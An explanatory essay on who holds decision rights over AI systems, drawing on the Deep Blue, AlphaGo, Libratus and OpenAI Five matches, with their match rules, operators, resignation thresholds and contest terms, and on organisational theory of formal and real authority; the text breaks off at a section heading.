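# Human roles and decision rights in operating game-playing and other advanced AI systems

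## What a decision right is and which decisions an AI system requires

In February 1996 Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, offered a draw in the fifth game of his match against Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. IBM's staff refused the offer, and Kasparov won the game. In *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move*, Horgan reports the team's explanation that the program never accepted draws and that only the people running it could.

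Every advanced AI system requires people to make decisions of this kind, such as what the system is for, how to build it, how much computing power to spend on it, when others may use it and when to switch it off. Public matches between people and programs are useful for studying these decisions because they have written rules and an audience. The most important programs here are Deep Blue; AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, which beat Lee Sedol in 2016; and OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in 2019. AI companies in 2026 face many of the same decisions, with more at stake.

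### Decision rights

A decision right is the recognised power to make a particular decision. Jensen and Meckling (1992), in *Specific and General Knowledge, and Organizational Structure*, define it as the right to decide on an action and to take it. They add that "right" has no moral content here. A person holds the right if their decision will take effect, ultimately because the state would enforce it. Under IBM's summary of the match *Rules*, Deep Blue's human operator could accept a draw with or without consulting the machine. This power fits the definition well, since a contract between Kasparov and IBM backed the summary.

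Different people can hold different rights over the same object. In Jensen and Meckling's example, a factory worker may have the right to run and maintain a machine but not to sell it and keep the money. Similarly, a customer who pays for access to a company's AI model has the right to use the model but not to sell it.

Jensen and Meckling argue that who should hold a decision right depends on what they call specific knowledge, which is knowledge that is hard to pass from one person to another. Good decisions need the knowledge and the right in the same place, which can be achieved by bringing the knowledge to the person with the right or by giving the right to the person with the knowledge. IBM did the former when it was offered a draw. According to The Independent's *Kasparov beats Blues*, the operators declined on the advice of the team's consultant, the grandmaster Joel Benjamin. A grandmaster's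 opinion is easy to pass on, although in this case the advice turned out badly.

Deep Blue's computation was much harder to pass on. The team told Horgan that a move might rest on a search of some 20 billion positions, of which the computer printed only the main line of play. Jensen and Meckling count knowledge as transferred only when the recipient understands it well enough to act on it. Buying a physics book does not meet that test, they note, and a printed line of chess moves hardly does either. When knowledge is this hard to transfer, their theory favours moving the decision right to whoever holds the knowledge. The organisation must then make sure that the new holder uses the right for the organisation's purposes. Jensen and Meckling had self-interested employees in mind, but with a machine the worry is whether the objective its builders gave it matches what they wanted.

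### The four steps of a decision

Several people usually share one decision. *Separation of Ownership and Control* (Fama and Jensen, 1983) divides the decision process into initiation (drawing up proposals), ratification (choosing which proposals go ahead), implementation (carrying them out) and monitoring (measuring how well the people responsible performed and rewarding them accordingly).

When a company considers releasing an AI model to users, a team proposes the release and assembles the test results, someone with authority approves or rejects it, engineers put an approved model into service, and others later examine how the decision turned out. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets Californian and European law, follows roughly this sequence. The company tests a model before deployment, records why it finds the remaining risk acceptable, with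 recommendations from an internal Safety Advisory Group and outside experts, and watches for trouble after launch. This is a looser kind of monitoring than Fama and Jensen's because it tracks the model and its users more than the people who approved the release. OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed a danger threshold by judging all the evidence, not by test results alone, so somebody must hold the right to make that judgement.

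Fama and Jensen mainly argue that large organisations separate ratifying and monitoring decisions from initiating and implementing them. They do so because the people who propose and carry out decisions often bear little of the resulting gain or loss, and may serve their own interests if nobody checks them. In a small organisation, where one or a few people have all the relevant knowledge, it is more efficient to let them do everything. The Deep Blue team seems to fit the small case, as its manager, Chung-Jen Tan, told Horgan "We just made a decision" about the draw.

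An AI company resembles the large organizations in Fama and Jensen's theory, but the theory covers only part of its problem. The separation they describe protects the people who receive the profits and bear the losses, who in most companies are the shareholders. OpenAI's framework concerns risks such as a single incident that kills more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage, and most of the victims would have no connection to the company. An approver who served the shareholders faithfully could still accept too much of that risk. This is one argument for giving outsiders, such as regulators, a role in ratifying or monitoring decisions.

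### Formal and real authority

A person can have the right to ratify decisions but little control over them. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions. They observe that shareholders formally control a board, but top executives may dominate the board and simply approve whatever their own divisions propose.

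Their model has a superior, who holds the formal right to decide, and a subordinate, who makes proposals. Several possible projects look identical until someone investigates them. The superior has probability *E* of learning what each project is worth, and the subordinate has probability *e*. If the superior learns this, she picks the project she prefers. If only the subordinate learns it, the superior accepts the subordinate's proposal, because the subordinate knows the projects and has interests that overlap at least partly with hers. If neither learns it, they do nothing, because at least one project is bad enough that choosing blindly would be worse than not choosing.

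Now put a human approver in the superior's place and a machine in the subordinate's. Suppose that *E* = 0.2 and *e* = 0.9.

| Who knows what the options are worth | Share of cases | Whose choice takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| The approver, whether or not the machine does too | 0.2 = 20% | The approver's |
| Only the machine | (1 − 0.2) × 0.9 = 72% | The machine's |
| Neither | (1 − 0.2) × (1 − 0.9) = 8% | No action |

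The human holds every formal right, and the machine in effect decides 72% of cases.

The formal right makes a difference only when both sides know the options and favour different ones. Both know the options in 0.2 × 0.9 = 18% of cases. If they favour the same option in four out of five of these, giving the machine the final say as well would change the outcome in 3.6% of all cases, and how much that matters depends on which cases they are.

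The figures also tend to change as the machine improves. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the benefit to the superior of a little more checking is proportional to 1 − *αe*, where *α* measures how well the subordinate's favourite project serves her. With *α* at 0.8, this factor is 0.60 when the machine knows the options half the time and 0.28 when it knows them nine times in ten. An approver who weighs the effort sensibly will therefore check less as the machine improves. If *E* falls from 0.2 to 0.1 as a result, the machine's share rises from 72% to 81%. Overload and urgent deadlines, which Aghion and Tirole also discuss, reduce checking too.

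Aghion and Tirole's leading argument for handing over formal authority is that people investigate harder when no one can overrule them. This argument mostly doesn't apply to a chess program, which runs the same search whether or not its operator may overrule it, so the case for delegating to a machine rests mainly on saving human time.

The other feature is an assumption that the subordinate's favourite project never harms the superior. Without this assumption, automatic approval becomes dangerous. Aghion and Tirole note in a footnote that a superior who knows nothing herself can still refuse to approve anything until the subordinate produces evidence that rules out the harmful project. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, similarly argues that structured safety documentation should be a condition for continuing any training of the most advanced models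 by reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). It describes full safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power, as an aspiration for this documentation. Requiring evidence works only if the approver can verify it, because otherwise she could still approve a harmful project.

### Degrees of automation

There are many possible arrangements between a person doing everything and a machine doing everything. The best-known list of them comes from research on remotely controlled underwater vehicles. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) sets out ten levels, roughly as follows.

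| Level | Division of the work |
|---|---|
| 1 | The person does the whole job, up to the point of handing it to the computer to carry out |
| 2 | The computer works out the options |
| 3 | The computer works out the options and suggests one, which the person may ignore |
| 4 | The computer selects an action, and the person may or may not take it |
| 5 | The computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves |
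| 6 | The computer selects an action and tells the person in time to stop it |
| 7 | The computer does the whole job and always reports what it did |
| 8 | The computer does the whole job and reports only if the person asks |
| 9 | The computer does the whole job, and the program determines whether to report |
| 10 | The program determines whether to do the job at all, and whether to report |

The step from level 5 to level 6 is probably the most important for decision rights. If the person stays silent, the system does nothing at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6. Beyond level 6, the person can only step in afterwards. Aghion and Tirole call this arrangement contingent delegation. The subordinate starts work without permission, and the superior can halt it later at some cost. She will do so only when the harm exceeds that cost, so smaller mistakes stand.

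The scale describes formal authority, which can differ from real authority. The approver in the worked example is formally at level 5, but in the 72% of cases where the machine has the relevant information and she has none, her approval doesn't change the result, which is the same as at level 7.

A system may also be automated to different levels in different parts of a job, which a single number cannot show. Sheridan later helped to refine the scale by applying it separately to four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Deep Blue, for example, chose the move, but a person had to play it on the board and press the clock. None of the original ten levels describes this combination of nearly full automation in choosing the action and none in carrying it out.

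### The decisions in a system's life

Eight kinds of decision arise around an AI system, roughly in the order below, and each has its own proposers and approvers.

The first decision is the project's goal, which shapes much of what follows, including when the project ends. Tan told Horgan that IBM was using chess to study parallel processing, in which many processors work on one problem at once, and that the project would wind down when IBM could learn no more about it from chess.

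The next decision is which method to use. Deep Blue relied on *game-tree search*, in which a program works through the possible moves, the replies to each, the replies to those, and so on. It examined every line of play up to 12 single moves deep and some lines further. No search can follow every line to the end of the game, so a program also needs an *evaluation function*, a formula that scores how promising a position is. Later systems use a *neural network*, a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters, that are learned automatically from data rather than set by a programmer's rules.

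Training is the process of adjusting a model's parameters. In *reinforcement learning*, the program tries actions and receives a score for the results, and the training procedure changes the parameters to make high-scoring actions more likely. In *self-play*, a program learns by playing games against itself or its earlier versions. A *training run* is one continuous period of training, which may last weeks or months, and a *checkpoint* is a copy of the model saved during the run. Checkpoints matter for decision rights because they make some decisions reversible. A team that dislikes the effect of a change can go back to an earlier copy.

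Somebody must also allocate compute, the computing power that a project may use, measured in chips, chip-hours or arithmetic operations. The supply is limited, so approving one team's request often means refusing another's.

Someone also has to set the test conditions, and whoever does has a good deal of influence over the result. In a match, these conditions include the time limits and the rules of play. For a company's model, they include the tasks, the pass marks and the *harness*, the software that feeds the model information and carries out its actions.

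Releasing a model usually involves more than one decision. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, distinguishes a research stage, in which the company keeps models in contained environments, from deployment inside the company and deployment to the public. A model therefore requires at least two release decisions, and its first users are the company's own staff.

Operation covers everything that happens while the system is in use. In a match, the operator enters the opponent's moves and plays the program's replies. Many systems in 2026 work as *agents*, which carry out a task by taking many actions themselves, such as running code or sending messages. With agents, it helps to separate planning decisions, about what to do and what counts as done, from execution decisions, such as which file to change.

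The last decision is whether to stop, which can arise at any point. A team may resign a lost game, halt a training run, interrupt an agent mid-task or withdraw a model that millions of people already use. Stopping later affects more people, and whoever has the right to order it is likely to lose more by doing so.

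## Running a match: operators, draws, resignations and changes between games

IBM supplied an operator for both of Deep Blue's matches against Kasparov. The operator entered Kasparov's moves and played the program's replies, which was mostly clerical work. *Kasparov vs. DEEP BLUE*, an eyewitness account of the 1996 match, describes Feng-hsiung Hsu, the machine's principal designer, as the operator, seated beside a terminal. IBM's people also had powers that were not clerical, and most of the arguments about the two matches concern those powers.

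### The 1996 rules

According to IBM's summary of the *Rules*, an operator sitting at the board could not get up or move about in a distracting way while Kasparov was thinking. He could tell Deep Blue how much time remained only if the program requested it. He had to write down the moves up to at least move 60 and give the arbiter a computer printout within an hour of the end of each game. IBM could replace him whenever it was not Kasparov's turn.

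If the operator entered or played a wrong move, the players went back to the position just before the mistake and the arbiter corrected the clocks, without penalizing IBM. When the arbiter could not work out the right times, he set a player's clock to *T* × *m*/*n*, where *T* is the time it showed when the mistake was discovered, *m* is the number of moves the player had made before the mistake, and *n* is the number he had made by the time of its discovery. For example, a player who had used 60 minutes for 24 moves, with the mistake after move 20, would go back to 50 minutes.

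A technical fault gave the operator more freedom. He could discuss the fault with anyone and re-enter the position in the computer, as long as it was not Kasparov's turn. Deep Blue's clock kept running during this time, except in a power failure.

IBM could also replace any or all of the hardware and software at any time during play. The only restriction was that it could not work inside the playing hall on Kasparov's turn. The summary does not limit this right to repairs, so IBM could apparently have paused partway through a game to change how the program judged positions. The summary also does not expressly forbid a person to choose Deep Blue's moves, although it is worded as if the machine would choose them. The summary condenses a longer contract, which may have been stricter.

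The operator had the explicit right to accept or offer a draw, or to resign, without consulting the machine, but he had no acknowledged say in how the game was played until it ended.

### What changed in 1997

Yergin (2005) reproduced the rules of the rematch in *A Blast from the past*, a post on a computer chess forum. Many clauses, including the one on draws and resignations, match those of 1996 almost word for word. The main differences follow.

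| Matter | 1996 | 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's mistake | Position and clocks restored | The same, plus five extra minutes for Kasparov |
| Time remaining | Operator could tell the program if it asked | Operator could tell the program whenever it was on move |
| Draw offers | No duty to inform the program | Operator had to enter offers and refusals promptly |
| Changes to hardware or software | Allowed at any time, but in the hall only when Kasparov was not on move | The same, but in the hall only if absolutely necessary, with five extra minutes for Kasparov |
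| Final say in disputes | The arbiter | An appeals board acceptable to both sides |

These changes did more for Kasparov's concentration than for his ability to check on the program. IBM now had to do whatever work it could from a control room, which kept engineers away from the board but also out of Kasparov's sight. The appeals board was supposed to monitor the hall and the other facilities both sides used, but the 1997 list has no counterpart to the duty to hand over a printout after each game, and Kasparov was soon asking for printouts.

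### The refused draw

Deep Blue's team decided whether to accept draws, although its programmers could have written a rule for this. Murray Campbell, one of the main developers, explained why in *Oral History of Murray Campbell* (Spicer, 2006). Grandmasters know from long experience that certain endings are drawn even though one side is ahead, such as a rook and two pawns against a rook and one pawn with all the pawns on the same side of the board. Deep Blue's evaluation would have counted the extra pawn as an advantage, so it would have refused every offer and played on until the 50-move rule ended the game, perhaps two hours later. Campbell thought this would be embarrassing and unsporting.

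The draw offer in the fifth game of 1996 came in a different kind of position. Tan, the team's manager, told Horgan that it was only move 23 and that nothing indicated which side stood better. The decision was left to humans because of the grandmasters' knowledge of endings, which was of little use here.

A draw is worth half a point, so playing on has a higher expected score only when a win is likelier than a loss. On Tan's description the two were about equally likely, so the decision was close. The match situation gave some reason to refuse, because the score was 2–2, Deep Blue had the white pieces, which carry a small advantage, and Kasparov would have them in the last game. But Kasparov was also learning how to play against the machine. Schaeffer and Plaat (1997), in *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, report a consensus after the match that he had grown stronger as it went on, and his improvement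 made a long game riskier for IBM than the position alone would suggest.

The team disagreed about whether refusing the draw was a mistake. Joseph Hoane, a programmer, called it the only human error of the match. Campbell denied that it was a human error, because the computer never accepted draws and this was "in the rules". That argument is weak, since the rules gave the choice to the operator, and Campbell acknowledged that the team could have accepted. His better argument was that the team had done what it thought right at the time, and that a side that is not losing to the world champion might as well play on. He added that everybody would have called the team brilliant if Deep Blue had won.

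The Deep Blue team had also rejected a draw offer two days earlier, at move 41 of game four, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kasparov, Chess Computer Draw Again*. That game ended in a draw anyway. It seems fairer to judge the refusals together, as a policy of playing on in level positions, than to pick out the one that went wrong. The policy was defensible, though the team was probably a little optimistic about Deep Blue's chances.

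IBM may have changed its mind by the rematch. In *Kasparov On Facing Deep Blue*, Kasparov told Doggers that the team had strict orders to offer a draw at move 20 to avoid repeating the experience of 1996. He attributed this to Miguel Illescas, a Spanish grandmaster who worked for IBM. Kasparov seems to have meant the last game, which he resigned after Deep Blue's 19th move, so any such order never took effect.

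### Resigning

People also had to decide when Deep Blue had lost. According to *Man vs Machine* on Kasparov's website, the operator resigned the second game of the 1996 match after 73 moves, when each side had a bishop and Kasparov had three pawns to Deep Blue's one. Resigning in a position like that saves time and gives up almost nothing. The main risk is that the person resigning has misjudged the position.

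The misjudged resignation in these matches was Kasparov's, in game two of the 1997 rematch. He resigned after Deep Blue's 45th move, in a position that analysts soon declared drawn. Black could have moved his queen to e3, with the prospect of checking the white king forever. Chess Programming Wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997* calls the position only possibly drawn. Kasparov told Doggers that he would have played the queen move against a human, but assumed that the machine could not have overlooked it.

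IBM's record of Deep Blue's search suggests that the program missed the checks. *Komodo 8* (Silver, 2014) reprints the entry for Deep Blue's 45th move. After 192 seconds, the program's evaluation was 1.62 pawns in its own favor, and its predicted continuation began with an exchange of queens. Silver then gave the position to Komodo 8, a much later program, which found the checks and put White's lead at only 0.40 of a pawn.

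Kasparov alone had the right to resign, and he used it because of a calculation he supposed the machine had made. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, this gave the machine real authority, though in an unusual form, since that authority rested on his mistaken belief about what the machine had calculated.

### Work between games

The team made little use of its right to change the program in 1996. The chips had arrived about three weeks before the match, and programming errors made the machine crash during play. Campbell told Horgan that the team was very conservative about changes because it could not test them properly between games. When Horgan asked whether tinkering after the first game had made Deep Blue lose the second, Campbell replied that it "had no influence". He also said the team could have patched weaknesses as they appeared but had not.

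Preparation for the rematch was much more thorough. Joel Benjamin, the team's grandmaster, worked full time on the program from August 1996. Hsu described the routine in *Oral History of Feng-Hsiung Hsu* (Spicer, 2005). Benjamin played the machine daily and took back moves until he found a way to beat it. He then explained the weakness, and the engineers adjusted the evaluation function. Campbell recalled that some moves Benjamin reported as stupid turned out to be good, so the engineers had to check each time whether the program or Benjamin was wrong.

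Hsu said that just before the match, a tuning procedure suggested giving king safety more weight, and the team raised the weights so far that they hit a ceiling. The program then gave the same score to a very unsafe king and an extremely unsafe one. In game one, it gave up a pawn in front of its own king to expose Kasparov's. The team discovered the effect of the new weights only when the program played.

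The team also considered having Deep Blue reply after five or ten seconds on every move, which would have put Kasparov under constant pressure and kept him from leaving the board. A search of this kind gains most of its depth in the first few seconds, and Campbell estimated that the last two minutes of a search might add a single move by one side. He thought the effect on Kasparov might more than make up for the weaker play, but he told Spicer that "we were too scared to do it."

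The team repaired at least one fault during the rematch. Deep Blue's last move in game one was strange, and Campbell later said that the program had failed to settle on a move and had chosen one at random. *Did a bug in Deep Blue lead to Kasparov's defeat?*, a thread on a chess forum, quotes Hsu's book on the project as reporting that Hoane had fixed the bug by game two. According to the thread, the book also discusses other changes, including one concerning files that might open later. (A file is a column of the board, and it is open when no pawns stand on it.) Benjamin had taught the engineers that lining up pieces behind a closed file and choosing when to open it can be better than opening it at once. Hsu credited this idea with much of the pressure on Kasparov in game two.

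If the team did turn up that setting overnight, human judgement contributed to the play that disturbed Kasparov the next day. The rules allowed the change. A programmer who changes a weight after studying the opponent's last game is taking part in the contest, though less directly than someone who chooses the moves.

### The opening of game six

People may well have chosen the most important move of the deciding game outright. Chess programs play their first moves from an opening book, a list of positions and replies that their makers prepare. Kasparov played a line of the Caro-Kann Defence that he had never used before and moved a pawn to h6 on his seventh turn. Deep Blue replied by giving up a knight for a pawn on e6, and Kasparov resigned eleven moves later.

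Kasparov had expected the knight to retreat. In a quotation on Chess Programming Wiki, he says machines did not sacrifice a piece without seeing a concrete gain, so he counted on the sacrifice not being in Deep Blue's opening book. To his "horror", Deep Blue captured immediately, and he concluded that someone had added the move to the book.

The timing of this preparation is disputed. *Kasparov slams Illescas 'confession'* (The Chess Connoisseur, 2009) summarises an interview in which Illescas recalled that the team had worked on this variation on the morning of the game. Kasparov did not believe this was a coincidence. He said IBM had also anticipated the unfamiliar line he played in game two.

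Other witnesses give an earlier date. Hsu told Spicer that the team had seen the exact position about two months before the match and shown it to a grandmaster. According to Doggers, Hsu and Benjamin both said that the capture had been in the book for weeks. When Doggers wrote to Illescas about this, Illescas deferred to Benjamin, who "knew better about the Caro–Kann". On balance, the testimony supports the earlier date, although all of it comes from people who worked for IBM. An early date also fits ordinary preparation, since articles on computer chess had already described a player using Kasparov's line to beat a program.

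Hsu added that the team had tested Deep Blue on the position and its evaluation favoured the side making the sacrifice. During the game, Deep Blue evaluated itself as about a pawn ahead even though it was down in material, so it might have chosen the capture without an opening book. He said other programs of the time misplayed this position by taking a pawn back and letting the attack lapse.

### Kasparov's suspicion of human help

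After game three, Kasparov suggested in public that people might have been choosing moves for Deep Blue. His evidence came from game two, where the program declined to win material at move 37 and played a quiet bishop move to e4, which he thought only the best human players could find. Eight moves later it missed what he considered an easy draw, and he could not see how one machine could do both.

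The computer scientists Schaeffer and Plaat offered an explanation. Deep Blue normally spent about three minutes on a move but took about 15 on this one. Its search first favored a queen move to b6 that won material, but a deeper search lowered that move's score because Kasparov would get strong play in return. The drop triggered extra search time, and the program found the bishop move, which kept the gains without allowing that play. The drawing line at the end of the game lay a few moves beyond what the program could search. A program that searches to a certain depth can easily find a subtle move within that depth and miss a simpler idea just past it.

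Kasparov told Doggers that when he asked for the reason, he heard that winning the pawns was "too dangerous", which he considered a human evaluation. He said a program should be able to show a line in which its score became bad, and that IBM never produced one.

*Deep Blue* (Price, 1998) reports second-hand a slightly different account that Hsu gave in a 1998 talk. In this version, the program rejected the queen move in favour of a pawn capture just before the bishop move. Hsu said he did not know why. The processors had examined the two moves in parallel, and the fairly basic files stored during play could not record what every chess chip was doing. He could have found out only by using the terminal while the program was thinking, which he was not allowed to do. If Price reported him correctly, IBM could not have given Kasparov a full explanation even if it had wanted to.

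According to Silver, IBM released the complete logs in 2000, in a raw and a readable version. The entries he reprints from game two support the view that the machine was choosing its own moves. One covers a pawn advance on move 26 that the grandmaster John Nunn called stunning for a computer. The log shows that the program began with the pawn move, switched to a king move and then a bishop move at the tenth level of search, and returned to the pawn move at the eleventh, with a score of 0.46 of a pawn, although Silver writes that it never considered anything else. Searches normally change between moves like this, and it would be odd for a human helper to leave such a record. The log of the final mistake, with its expected queen exchange, also supports this view.

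These logs are limited evidence, however, because IBM made them and published them three years after the event. Repeating the search would not settle the matter either, because Hsu told Horgan that the same program on the same hardware might behave differently when restarted in the same position. A better test is whether a computer could have found the moves, since the suspicion rested mainly on the belief that none could. Campbell said in 2005 that newer programs could reproduce practically every move Deep Blue had played, given enough time, which removes that reason for suspicion.

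Kasparov's objection to the conditions is much stronger than his accusation. IBM both played in the match and sponsored it, and Schaeffer and Plaat point out that it paid all the officials who were supposed to be impartial. They add that this had not troubled Kasparov in 1996, when he won. The computer scientist Ken Thompson watched the machine, but Kasparov replied that even an expert observer could do little once the program had crashed and restarted, which he said happened more than once in the rematch. He compared a crash to a heart attack, after which the game should be over. The 1997 rules allowed a restart, with Deep Blue's clock running, and did not require IBM to restore the program to its earlier state or to let anyone verify that it had.

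There is no good evidence that a person chose Deep Blue's moves in game two. But IBM had kept the right to alter the program during play, and nobody outside the company could confirm how it had used that right.

### Stricter rules in 2003

The rules for Kasparov's next big match against a machine closed most of these gaps. He played the program Deep Junior in New York in January and February 2003, and the match ended in a tie. ChessBase's *Man vs Computer* (2003) gives the text of the rules. The operator was to be "a mechanical extension of the computer", with little or no influence on the result beyond a few listed powers. Only the machine could choose its moves, without help from an outside computer or chess expert, and it could not be connected to the internet.

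The operator could not change the program's settings during a game, force it to move or delay its moves. If the operator played a wrong move and pressed the clock, Kasparov received ten extra minutes. A second such mistake in the same game meant that the program lost. After a crash, the team had to restore the program as closely as possible to a configuration they had given the arbiter beforehand, while a technical arbiter recorded the work.

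The operator had to hand over a log of each stage of the search, with scores and times, within about half an hour of the end of a game. He also had to provide a copy of the program so that officials could recreate a disputed position. The arbiter and the rules committee kept this material confidential. A similar arrangement might well have settled the argument over game two in a day, and it would not have required IBM to show its program to Kasparov.

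The operator could accept or refuse a draw offer at his discretion and consult named team-mates for up to ten minutes. He could offer a draw only if the program's score was close to level or it was repeating moves. The game ended at once if it reached a position that the program's endgame database listed as drawn. Kasparov formally acknowledged that the operator understood chess much less well than he did and would ultimately have to rely on the machine's judgement about draws. This comes close to a written admission that the program really made these decisions, although the operator had formal authority over them.

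Between games the team could still change anything, and it seems to have made heavy use of this. In ChessBase's *Kasparov knows more about Deep Junior than we do*, a team member recalled feeling after the first game that everything needed changing. Organisers had come to accept work between games as a legitimate part of the contest, much like a human player's preparation with his seconds, and were strict only during play.

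### AlphaGo against Lee Sedol

Google DeepMind gave up the option of changing AlphaGo between games when it froze the program before its match against Lee Sedol in Seoul in March 2016. The same version played all five games and, unlike Lee, could not use earlier games to adapt to its opponent. One practical reason for freezing such a program is that its knowledge is stored in neural networks with millions of parameters. An engineer cannot correct one bad habit by adjusting a single weight, as the Deep Blue team could, and more training may break something that used to work.

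Aja Huang, a DeepMind researcher and strong amateur player, was the operator. He placed AlphaGo's stones on the board and entered Lee's moves. DeepMind had decided in advance that the program would resign when it estimated its chance of winning at below about 20%, so Huang did not have to make that decision. DeepMind set this rule partly out of courtesy, since professional Go players do not drag out lost games.

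Such a rule depends on the accuracy of the program's estimate of its winning chances. In game four, Lee's 78th move created complications that AlphaGo misjudged. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, reported during the game that the program made its mistake on move 79, when its estimated chance of winning was still about 70%, and that the estimate fell sharply only around move 87. AlphaGo resigned after move 180. In this case the error delayed the resignation and did no harm. An error in the other direction would have made AlphaGo resign a game it could have won, and under a fixed rule Huang would have had no role in preventing it.

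DeepMind waited until the match was over to address the weakness, although this risked the same failure in game five, which AlphaGo won. DeepMind then trained stronger versions, one of which beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, 3–0 in May 2017.

### A resignation rule with a measured error

DeepMind's *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017) describes how AlphaGo Zero, the next program in the series, set its own resignation threshold. The program learned entirely from self-play, and stopping hopeless games early saved a great deal of computing time. It resigned when its value for the current position and its value for the best available move both fell below the threshold. Values run from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win, so a 20% chance of winning corresponds to −0.6.

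If the resignation threshold is too high, a side will resign games it could still have won. Nobody can tell from a resigned game whether this happened, so DeepMind turned resignation off in 10% of the self-play games to count how often a side that would have resigned went on to win. The training system automatically adjusted the threshold to keep the share of these false resignations below 5%.

Suppose that the program plays 25,000 games and finishes 2,500 of them without resignations. At one threshold, a side would have resigned in 2,000 of the 2,500 and went on to win 80 of those. The error rate is 4%, which is acceptable. At a higher threshold it would have resigned in 2,200 and won 154, which is 7%, so the system must choose a lower one. (These counts of resignations and wins are invented for illustration.)

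People still made the important decision, how much error to accept, but they no longer had to judge individual games or choose the value at which a position counted as hopeless. The 5% applies only to games AlphaGo Zero played against an equally strong copy of itself. A weaker opponent would presumably fail to win more of the games it was winning, so a team that wanted every possible half-point from a human champion would have reason to choose a stricter limit.

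### Libratus repairs itself overnight

Libratus, a poker program from Carnegie Mellon University, automated another job that IBM's grandmasters and engineers had done by hand. In January 2017 it played 120,000 hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em against four leading professionals over 20 days and won decisively. Its makers, Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, describe it in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* (2018).

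In no-limit poker a player may bet almost any amount, so no program can prepare a reply to every bet. Libratus worked out a strategy in advance for a limited set of bet sizes and rounded other early bets to one of these. The rounding caused small errors, and the professionals, who compared notes in the evenings, looked for bet sizes that exploited the errors.

Each night, Libratus also searched for gaps in its strategy. It ranked them by how often its professional opponents had used them and how far the opponents' bets were from the sizes it had prepared for. It then computed proper replies for the most important few and added these to its strategy for the next day. Libratus used the bets only to decide which part of its own strategy to improve first, not to model and exploit the professionals' habits.

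For Deep Blue, a grandmaster found the weakness, engineers diagnosed it and a programmer made the change. Libratus did all three itself. But Brown and Sandholm had a supercomputer to run it on, and before the match they had chosen what counted as a gap in its strategy, how to rank the gaps and how the program would compute the repairs. They therefore did not need to look at any hands of poker to keep the program improving.

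### Tournaments with and without operators

When programs play each other, an operator's actions could be unfair to the other programs, so organisers have limited what operators may do. The rules of the World Computer Chess Championship have long allowed operators only to enter moves during play and to give the program the time on the clock when it requests it.

Online events have removed the operator. In the Top Chess Engine Championship, the organisers' software passes the moves between the programs and keeps the time. It can also end a game early under fixed rules. It declares a draw if both programs' scores stay close to zero for a set number of moves late in the game, and a win if both scores show the same side far ahead for long enough. Because the rules require both scores, a program cannot gain by reporting an inflated score.

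This would not have solved Campbell's problem of the drawn rook ending that a program wrongly evaluates as winning. Under the championship's rules, such a game continues until a repetition, the 50-move rule or an endgame database settles it. Campbell's team kept the decision on draws for itself to spare a human opponent two pointless hours, a reason that does not apply in a tournament between programs.

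## Setting the terms of a contest

The rules, time limits, hardware and permitted inputs that people choose for a contest determine what a win shows. A program that wins at one minute per move may not be stronger than its opponent at a slower pace. Kasparov and IBM settled their terms in a contract. In most of the later contests, the company that built the program chose the terms, sometimes for both sides, and outsiders could only object afterwards.

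### OpenAI Five's version of Dota 2

In Dota 2, two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. Each player controls one character, called a hero, from a pool of more than 100, and buys items that make the hero stronger. In June 2018, OpenAI (2018) announced that OpenAI Five had begun to beat amateur teams at a much more restricted version of the game. Both sides had to use the same five heroes. Neither could place wards, which reveal parts of the map, or fight Roshan, a powerful monster that teams compete to kill. Each hero also had its own invulnerable courier, a unit that delivers items, whereas a team normally shares one courier that can be killed.

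OpenAI loosened these terms in stages.

| | June 2018 | 5 August 2018 | Late August 2018 | April 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heroes | The same five for both teams | Pool of 18 | Line-ups from a third party | Pool of 17 |
| Wards and Roshan | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Couriers | Five, invulnerable | Five, invulnerable | One, mortal | One, mortal |
| Opponents | Amateurs and semi-professionals | Five strong players, four of them former or current professionals | Two professional-level teams | OG, the world champions |
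| Result | Won most games | Won 2–1 | Lost both games | Won 2–0 |

The August match gives the clearest evidence of how much the terms mattered, because the program and its opponents were the same in the first and third games and only the right to choose the program's heroes changed. In the first game, OpenAI Five picked its own heroes, estimated its chance of winning at 95%, and won in under 22 minutes. For the third, OpenAI let the audience pick the program's heroes, and the audience chose a deliberately bad line-up (OpenAI, 2018). The program estimated its chance of winning at 2.9% before play began, and it lost.

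The five couriers also affected the style of play, because they constantly brought healing items that let the program's heroes keep attacking when they would normally have had to retreat. Many observers felt that this was not real Dota. OpenAI began training the program with a single courier only six days before it published the results of the late August games, so the program had little time to adapt. OpenAI nevertheless wrote in *The International 2018* (2018) that it did not blame the change for the two losses.

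*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that two limits on the game remained when the program played OG in April 2019. Players could use only 17 of the 117 heroes, and nobody could use four items that let a player control several units at once. Fixed scripts also still controlled which abilities the program's heroes improved first, which items they bought, which of those they kept ready for use, and where the courier went. People had therefore made these partly strategic decisions before the match. Berner and colleagues thought the program could play better without the scripts but saw no need to remove them once it was superhuman.

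The hero limit was the more serious of the two. *Towards Playing Full MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which describes a later system for a similar game, calls it OpenAI Five's major limitation. The limit made most of the professionals' knowledge of other heroes useless and made choosing heroes much easier for a computer. With 17 heroes there are 4,900,896 possible pairs of teams, so OpenAI could calculate the program's estimated chance of winning for each pair in advance, but with 117 heroes there are about 22 quadrillion. Irpan (2019), in *OpenAI Finals*, pointed out that this shortcut would fail with the full pool and that the program would have to learn to choose heroes instead.

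OpenAI tried to widen the pool by training with up to 25 heroes for several weeks, but reported that the program reached only about the 95th percentile of players with the new heroes, which was not good enough for the final. The win over OG therefore shows that the program could beat a top team at a large part of Dota 2, but not that it could do so at the full game.

### Opening the program to the public

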